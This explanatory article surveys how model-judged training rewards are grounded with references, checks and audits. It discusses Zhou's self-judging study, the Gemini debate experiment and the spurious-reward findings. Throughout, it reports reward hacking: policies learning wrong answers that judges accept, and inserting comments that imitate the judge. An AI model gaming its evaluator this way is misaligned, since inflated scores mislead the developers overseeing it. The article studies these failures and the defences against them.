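# Grounding model-judged rewards with verifiable checks, reference answers and human audits

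## What is a model-judged reward, and what does it mean to ground it?

A model-judged reward is a score that a language model gives to an answer during training. The training procedure uses this score to change the model that wrote the answer, called the *policy*. The model that scores is the *judge*, and sometimes one model fills both roles. Developers use judges where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with medical advice, research summaries or fiction. *Grounding* such a reward means tying it to information that neither the policy nor the judge generated, such as a doctor's answer, the output of a program or a document.

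One question in the medical training data published with *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. His base deficit, a measure of how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq for a full correction, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction can do harm. A program could check the dose against a number, but no simple program can score the explanation that the question also calls for.

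### How rewards change a model

The policy writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's weights so that the better-scored answers become more likely. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write the goal as maximising

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\,a}\left[R(q,a)\right],$$

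the average reward $R$ over training questions $q$ and the answers $a$ that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces. The expression leaves open where $R$ comes from. An exact-match program, a judge and a human rater all fit the same slot, and the optimiser treats their numbers alike.

Two training methods recur in this field. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

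$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. If four of the 16 recommend 150 mEq and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per question than older methods used, because each advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers.

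When a judge supplies the rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small but consistent bias push the policy as hard as a large error. For example, a judge that gives long answers 0.52 and short ones 0.50 produces the same advantages as a judge that gives them 1 and 0.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the other method, DPO, which needs no numerical rewards. It works on pairs: for a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the policy that would be optimal for a given reward if drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ carried a cost. Solving that relation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question, and this term cancels when two answers to one question compete. Training then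 minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the cost of drift. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A judge can supply the pairs by accepting one answer and rejecting another.

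### From programs to judges

For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a *checker*, a program or fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues credit it with substantial progress in both fields, but say it does not extend to tasks that have several valid answers whose quality depends on context.

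On the bicarbonate question, a checker that looks for "150 mEq" would reject "three 50 mEq ampoules", which is the same dose. It would also accept a response that reaches 150 mEq through a wrong formula, because a right-or-wrong reward on the outcome carries no information about the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of structured grading, treats this as a reason to add graded criteria even where a correct final answer exists.

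A model judge follows written instructions and returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two answers. It is cheap to run many thousands of times, and it can handle wordings that no one wrote a rule for. Among the older alternatives, expert graders are expensive and do not always agree. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these metrics perform poorly on stories and instructions. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to pick up on length and formatting, according to Gunjal and colleagues.

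A model-judged reward is not guaranteed to be right. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees and uses "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators that lack them. Many other authors call both "verifiers", which makes some claims in this literature sound stronger than they are.

What a judge has in front of it also varies. A *reference-free judge* sees the question and the answer and nothing else. Other judges also see a reference answer, or work through a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. The bicarbonate question has seven criteria, among them the correct formula, a recommendation of about 150 mEq and a reason for correcting only in part. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, the reward is

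$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In the version of their method that uses this formula, Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoided pitfalls at 0.9. The seven weights here add up to 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula, shows the arithmetic and uses the patient's data, but then recommends all 780 mEq in the first four hours, about five times the dose that the reference answer recommends. A lenient judge would credit it with one essential criterion and two important ones, for a reward of 2.4/5.3, or about 0.45.

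### Two kinds of error, and reward hacking

A judge can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts; the difference between them, Youden's index, is zero when the verdicts carry no information. If a share $a$ of the policy's answers is correct, the judge's overall pass rate is

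$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured these quantities for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it judged its own answers to grade-school math problems without a reference answer. Before any training against its verdicts, the judge accepted about 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Only 21% of the answers were correct, because Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy with an answer format that suppresses reasoning. The judge accepted 72% of all answers, and by the formula above, roughly seven in ten of those were wrong.

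A policy can raise its reward under such a judge by getting more answers right or by producing wrong answers that the judge accepts. The second is *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. This requires no intent on the model's part, since the optimiser strengthens whatever scored well. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained models on open-ended tasks for *SCOPE*. Their rubric judge tended to favour longer outputs, and without a length penalty the policy wrote longer and longer answers.

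### One step of self-play, and five places to ground it

In *self-play*, the model also produces the tasks. A *proposer* writes them, a *solver* answers them, and training updates both. The two are often the same model under different prompts, as in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). Self-play is attractive because it needs no human to write questions or mark answers, but this also means that outside information enters the loop only where someone has arranged to add it.

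**The source of the task** is the earliest such place. A proposer can write tasks from its own weights alone or from an outside text. *SPICE* (2025) uses a large document corpus, and Kwan and colleagues use English Wikipedia. For example, a proposer might receive an article on metabolic acidosis and write the bicarbonate question from it, inventing the patient but taking the medical facts from the article.

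**The gate** then decides whether the task enters the training pool. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), where the tasks are small programs, the training code runs each proposed program and checks its syntax, safety and determinism before storing it. Pu and colleagues also run each program twice and admit it only if both runs succeed and give the same result. Clinical vignettes can't be executed, so Kwan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model to check that each task names things the solver can look up and relates to the source document. They also drop tasks on which the solver's average rubric score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. A gate like this is only partly grounded, because a model judges whether the task fits the outside document.

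The solver now writes a group of answers, and the reward needs a standard to compare them with. **The reference answer** can be that standard. Pu and colleagues get theirs from the Python interpreter, which runs the program and shows what it prints. They also ran versions without this grounding, and the arithmetic changes little. The ungrounded solver gets a *self-consistency reward*, which scores each answer by the share of the solver's 16 answers that match it. If twelve of 16 responses to the bicarbonate question say 780 mEq and three say 150, each of the twelve gets 0.75 and each of the three gets 0.19. The reward still lies between 0 and 1 and still works with GRPO, but the standard is now the solver's own majority answer.

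**The evidence the judge sees** can add outside information even when no reference answer exists. Kwan and colleagues give their judge the source document and have it write the rubric from that. The solver never sees the document and has to search for what it needs. If the document explains why doctors only partially correct acidosis, the judge can require that explanation in the rubric, even if it wouldn't have recalled it unaided.

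The scores then go to GRPO, which updates the weights. The solver is rewarded for scoring well, and the proposer for setting tasks that are hard for the current solver. Pu and colleagues set the proposer's reward to one minus the solver's success rate. Kwan and colleagues use a difficulty reward that peaks when the solver averages half marks and falls to zero when it averages full marks or zero. This suits GRPO, because a group of identical scores gives it no advantages to learn from.

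**Human review** can happen at any of these stages, but only on a sample. A clinician might read a few dozen scored answers and record how often the judge passed one containing a dangerous dose. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-on-the-loop" for systems in which an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. They put nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in this category, using a partly automated classification.

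### Grounding that shapes and grounding that measures

Outside information can shape training, either through the reward or by determining which tasks the policy trains on. It can also be used only for measurement, with the results hidden from both the policy and the judge. Zhou used exact match against known solutions in both ways. In the main runs, the model answered questions and judged its own answers, and DPO trained it to prefer the ones it accepted. Exact match was used only to measure how many answers were correct. In a control run with the same algorithm and data, exact match picked the preferred answers instead.

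Training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 0.14 but left accuracy flat, whereas training on exact match raised accuracy by 0.03 and left the pass rate about the same. The accuracy gain is small, but the comparison is clean and shows that the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than from DPO. Without the hidden check, the rising pass rate would have looked like progress, although the check prevented nothing in the main runs.

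Developers cannot simply use every check for both purposes. Training optimises the model against any check inside the reward, so a flaw in the check becomes a way to earn reward, as with the rubric that gives 0.45 for a fivefold overdose. A check outside the reward avoids this problem only as long as nobody tunes on it. If developers keep whichever version of the model does best in the audit, or rewrite the judge's prompt after each audit, the audit is also shaping training, and they will need new questions to measure with.

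## What happens when the judge has nothing to compare an answer with?

Without a reference answer, a judge may solve the problem itself and compare its result with the answer given, or it may only check whether the answer looks right. The difference matters when the judge's verdicts are used as the training reward. Zhou's July 2026 study, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the consequences for small models.

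### The hidden-check audit

Zhou's main policy was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou then prompted the same model to judge the answers, describing it as a strict educational grader and telling it to solve the problem independently. It scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou then paired accepted with rejected answers to the same question for DPO.

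For the audit, the policy answered 1,319 separate test questions, and Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with those of the hidden exact-match check.

Over three runs with different random seeds, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20.

The pass rate hardly changed in the control run rewarded by exact match. It rose by 0.14 in the judge-trained run from the same comparison, which is less than the 0.22 in the headline result but still clearly more than in the control run.

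### How large the gap can get

The formula for the pass rate $p$ also gives its distance from accuracy $a$. With FNR, the false-negative rate, for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects (1 − TPR), the difference is

$$p-a = a(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}.$$

The judge-truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy, or equivalently the share of answers that are wrong but pass minus the share that are right but fail. Before training, the gap was 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or about 0.51. After self-play, the judge's Youden's index had fallen to 0.06, with a pass rate of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.20. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.93 and a false negative rate of about 0.01, so the gap grew to 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01, or about 0.74.

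FPR cannot exceed 1 and FNR cannot fall below 0, so the gap can never exceed $1-a$. A policy that gets 95% of its answers right can have a gap of at most 0.05, however bad its judge. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it is arithmetic and no experiment could break it. What an experiment can show is whether training pushes the gap towards the ceiling. Zhou repeated the self-play runs at four model sizes, with the same model as policy and judge each time, and audited them on 128 questions:

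| Qwen3 size | Accuracy before | FPR before | Pass rate after | Accuracy after | Gap after | Ceiling (1 − accuracy after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.159 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.331 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.391 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The 8B judge accepted the fewest wrong answers before training but ended with the highest pass rate, so its lower initial error rate did not visibly protect it.

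A judge's error rate also depends on which model writes the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker and judge errors, cites a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The strong models' mistakes were harder to spot, even though the models had not been trained against the judge.

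The gap can understate the judge's errors because false positives and false negatives cancel out. If half the answers are correct and the judge misjudges 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, the gap is zero even though the judge is poor. An audit therefore needs to report the false positive rate and the false negative rate separately.

### Why larger judges and a panel failed

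Zhou re-scored the trained 4B policy's answers with judges that were not used in its training. Over self-play, the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that Gemma-3-12B accepted rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, 3.5 times the policy's size, accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the original judge had accepted. So the policy had moved towards answers that language models from several developers tend to accept, rather than merely picking up the quirks of one judge.

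*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even when the author's identity was hidden. This bias may have made Zhou's self-judge worse, but it can't explain the Llama and Gemma results, since neither model wrote the answers it judged.

Zhou also formed a panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three did. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, and their errors are correlated. But in the run with the 55% figure, three independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have passed 47%. Most of the failure came from the individual judges being lenient, and even the strictest accepted 57% of the wrong answers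 on its own.

Correlation between the judges' errors mattered more in a test on code that Zhou ran before any optimisation. Individually, the three judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs, and all three accepted the same 16%. The panel therefore accepted fewer wrong programs than its best member, but 2.4 times as many as it would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

Work on panels outside training also finds that judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated samples, the ten are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*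 (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best single judge.

Training with the panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had never been on the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which does not include Zhou's study, found no reinforcement learning tests of the judge-aggregation methods it covered, so Zhou's DPO result is early evidence on how judge aggregation works in training.

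Two other defences also failed. Training the Qwen policy against a Llama judge left a gap of 0.40. When told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou left the policy's answer in view but required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. On 128 test questions, this commit-first rule cut the false positive rate from 0.719 under the recompute prompt to 0.012. It also raised the Youden's index of a Llama-3.1-8B judge from 0.08 to 0.91.

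Blind solving goes further by hiding the policy's answer until the judge has produced its own. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-play.

Under blind solving a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. This gives a second bound,

$$\text{FPR} \le 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved these problems 93% of the time as a blind judge, so its FPR could be at most about 0.07. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often end in different numbers. The recompute prompt's 0.719 is about ten times this ceiling, so the judge cannot have been solving independently and comparing, whatever its instructions were. Zhou's explanation is anchoring, meaning that seeing the policy's answer first pulls the judge towards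 it.

The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of anchoring, because commit-first judging also replaces the judge's verdict with a matching rule. In Zhou's later runs with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the blind solver had 2,048 and could reason before answering. Some of the improvement in those runs may come from the additional reasoning.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had already tried a similar idea for evaluation, giving each judge its own answer as a reference. Over 11 models and 21 tasks, this raised the correlation between a model's skill at judging and its skill at answering by 0.35 on average. But a judge that relies on its own answer will reject correct ones when its own is wrong.

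Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward. The blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, while the ordinary judge's FPR on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy stayed flat under both rewards, so blind solving only stopped the false progress. It is also not strictly grounding, because the judge produces the standard itself, and it protects training only as long as the judge's mistakes differ from the policy's.

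### Code, and a Gemma policy

Zhou's maths runs used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, and that format might have caused the whole effect. The code test did not use it. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and could reason at length before each one. The same model judged the programs, and hidden unit tests checked which ones worked.

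Instead of training a model, Zhou selected the program with the best judge score from a growing number of candidates, which approximates optimising against the judge with less compute. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the gap was 58.8 points, but the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, so the extra samples mostly gave the judge more chances to be wrong.

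Commit-first judging helped only the judges that could solve the problems. With 16 candidates, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. It shrank from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B did no better. About 60% of the 8B judge's gap remained, a much weaker result than the near-perfect one on grade-school maths.

The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. On these same programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.11 under a strict prompt and +0.72 under a lenient one, so neither number is a good measure of the programs' quality.

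Zhou then repeated the maths self-play with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five seeds, the pass rate rose from 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, while accuracy stayed at about 0.24. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. The three runs with inflated pass rates also produced much longer outputs, and 40 to 44% of their answers hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Since the setup was the same each time, whether the policy learned to exploit the weakness within the short training run seems to have depended on chance.

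When Qwen3-4B supplied the reward as a blind solver instead, none of three seeds inflated. Only two of those three had inflated under the ordinary judge, so the third run shows little about whether a blind solver prevents inflation. Zhou's re-scoring of the same texts from two inflated runs gives stronger evidence. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers as an ordinary judge and at most 1% as a blind solver.

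### How far the result carries

Qwen3-4B can solve 93% of the GSM8K problems when it is free to reason, but the answer format held the policy to 21%, which gave the blind judge an unusual advantage. In ordinary self-play, the policy and the judge might work under the same conditions and reach the same wrong answers. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

The models were also small (at most 14 billion parameters), and the effect was weaker with a Llama-3.1-8B policy. Where accuracy was high, Zhou found little or no gap, as the bound requires. Lin and colleagues' results fit this. Before training, their judges overestimated the share of correct answers by only 1 to 7 percentage points on GSM8K, but by 23 to 36 points on a creative-writing task.

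Commit-first judging also needs an answer that a program can match, such as a number, which a summary or a piece of medical advice doesn't have. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead but did not test this, and policies can exploit rubrics too. These tasks would also need a substitute for the hidden check, most likely people reading a sample of answers.

No other group appears to have repeated Zhou's experiment exactly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which describes Zhou's experiment as the closest earlier work, reports that within one model family, policies hacked weaker judges faster. Arithmetic slips were about as common under weak judges as under strong ones (9 to 12 of every 40 errors examined), so the policies were not simply exploiting a weak judge's poor arithmetic.

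The best independent evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition maths. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and saw no reference answers. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

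Unlike training with Zhou's judge, training with this one improved the policy before the policy learned to exploit the judge. A developer could in principle stop training when performance peaks, but can't tell when that is without known answers. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained directly on judge rewards ended up hacking the judge.

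To fix this, they had the same policy act as a critic and argue against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed.

Two papers report better results with reference-free judges. *RLSR* (2025) claims that self-judging without known answers can produce training dynamics comparable to those of formal verification, though it describes reward hacking in smaller models. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge of about 26 billion parameters built by their company, FuturixAI. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. They saw no reward hacking over 100 training steps.

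This is a counterexample to the idea that a judge has to see a reference answer to be useful, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was much larger than the policy, the policy already solved most of the problems, and training lasted only 100 steps. The judge also had some outside information, because Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers so that a score of 0.8 would mean about an 80% chance of being correct. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when it was trained with the answer key, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

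## Can a model improve on random rewards or on agreement with itself?

Zhou's policy earned more reward without getting more answers right. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a policy got more answers right under a reward that contained no information about correctness. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. A coin toss accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its Youden's index is zero. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training on the true answers.

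They also tried several rewards between these extremes. Each run lasted 300 steps and started from an accuracy of 49.4%:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers that the untrained model gave | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer that the researchers knew to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
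| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Most other models did not behave this way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. Versions of Meta's Llama 3 and of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so researchers have looked for the cause of the reported gains in the training algorithm, in what the model had learned earlier, and in how the papers measured progress.

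### How noise can push in one direction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards penalise some answers while rewarding others. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and their effects on the model cancel on average. Rewarding mostly correct answers therefore doesn't explain the improvement, which Shao and colleagues attribute to GRPO's clipping rule.

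GRPO often makes several small updates from one batch of answers. During these updates it compares the current probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the batch. With a common clipping setting, a reward stops raising a token's probability once the ratio of new to old exceeds 1.2, and a penalty stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Only penalties still affect a token whose ratio is above 1.2, and only rewards still affect one whose ratio is below 0.8. When rewards are random, clipping therefore pulls these tokens back towards their old probabilities on average.

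The downward pull fails for tokens that were already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two examples. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and small random updates mostly stay inside it. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward pull began, which is impossible, but the upward pull still applies if it falls below 0.68. Over many batches, likely tokens therefore become more likely, whatever the rewards were.

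Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping, either directly or by making only one update per batch so the ratio stayed at 1. Random rewards then gave no robust improvement, though the unclipped runs were erratic and some improved by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same Qwen model under random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO, left accuracy flat, as theory predicts. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting policy already preferred. This drift is therefore not specific to language models, and it can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

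Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping explains the gains. They derived bounds on its contribution and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its probabilities spread over possible outputs, but lower entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. Much of this fits the earlier account, because concentrating a policy on its most common behaviors improves it only if those behaviors are good.

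The two groups disagree more sharply about which models benefit. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families too. The choice of training questions may explain some of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training with random rewards on a narrow set of questions improved the model if it already gave the correct answers high probability, but training on a broad set made the model worse. Training on the broad set also raised entropy, whereas Chen and colleagues derive that clipping lowers it.

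In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still gave clipping bias as the explanation and wrote that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvement in capability.

### Better habits, or leaked answers?

Clipping could explain why a model does more of what it was already most likely to do, but accuracy rises only if that behaviour is better than the model's average behaviour.

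Shao and colleagues found one such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, but only 28.0% of the answers it reasoned in words. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the rewards that worked, 58% of the accuracy gain came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

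They then induced the habit without training, by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which suggests why strengthening a habit doesn't help every model. Even for Qwen, the use of code didn't explain all of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect-label reward worked as well on MATH-500 as before.

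Wu and colleagues have a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

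To remove the leak, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested on 300 others. True rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at best, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance.

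This is good evidence that the gain on MATH-500 doesn't reflect a general improvement in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that memorised answers caused the whole gain, because long decimal arithmetic also differs from the problems on which writing Python had helped the model. Shao and colleagues note that the model stays accurate on common benchmarks when the numbers in the questions change, which it couldn't do by recalling answers alone. But their results on newer questions are consistent with the leak. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a 30-problem competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training cutoff, the rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

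The model's habits and test leakage can both contribute to the improvement. Clipping would make the model's likely outputs even more likely, and on a leaked test those include the right answers.

### How much of the gain was real?

The reported starting accuracy of 49.4% may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. Typical causes were an unsuitable prompt format, a program that failed to find the answer in the response, or a tight limit on response length. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the original model under a proper evaluation.

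Wu and colleagues also found that wrapping the questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the untrained base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model getting used to the format. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant filler text in the prompt could sometimes raise the model's accuracy before training considerably.

The Python sentence gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It added 15.0 points without any training, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. A low baseline can't explain why the training changed the model's behaviour, but it does make the gain much less impressive, because a developer could have got most of it from that one sentence.

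### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training on general text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens in *mid-training*, a stage that uses selected text, some of it aimed at particular tasks. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and each then trained on both sets of answers. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates.

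| Author of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The 80% figure is striking but the least informative. That run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. Identifying the successful run would also require an answer key, so the process as a whole would use outside information. The later checkpoint's result on its own answers depends less on a single run, since the average is still 11.7 points without the best one.

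These results count against two of the simpler explanations. The model can't have memorised the answers from the web, because the problems were synthetic. Both checkpoints also learned from the same answers and still ended up far apart, which counts against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The cause must lie partly in what the later checkpoint had learned during mid-training. Mao and colleagues call this property *reachability*, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training, but the term doesn't explain the mechanism behind the difference between the checkpoints.

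In a second experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. After training on these prompts with random rewards, a checkpoint from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training could hardly have taught the model how to solve real problems, but it could have strengthened a way of working that the instruction prompted.

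*Mirage or Method?* studies a wider range of models and tasks and reaches a compatible conclusion. It found that such surprising results depended mainly on whether the pretrained model could already solve the task within a few attempts.

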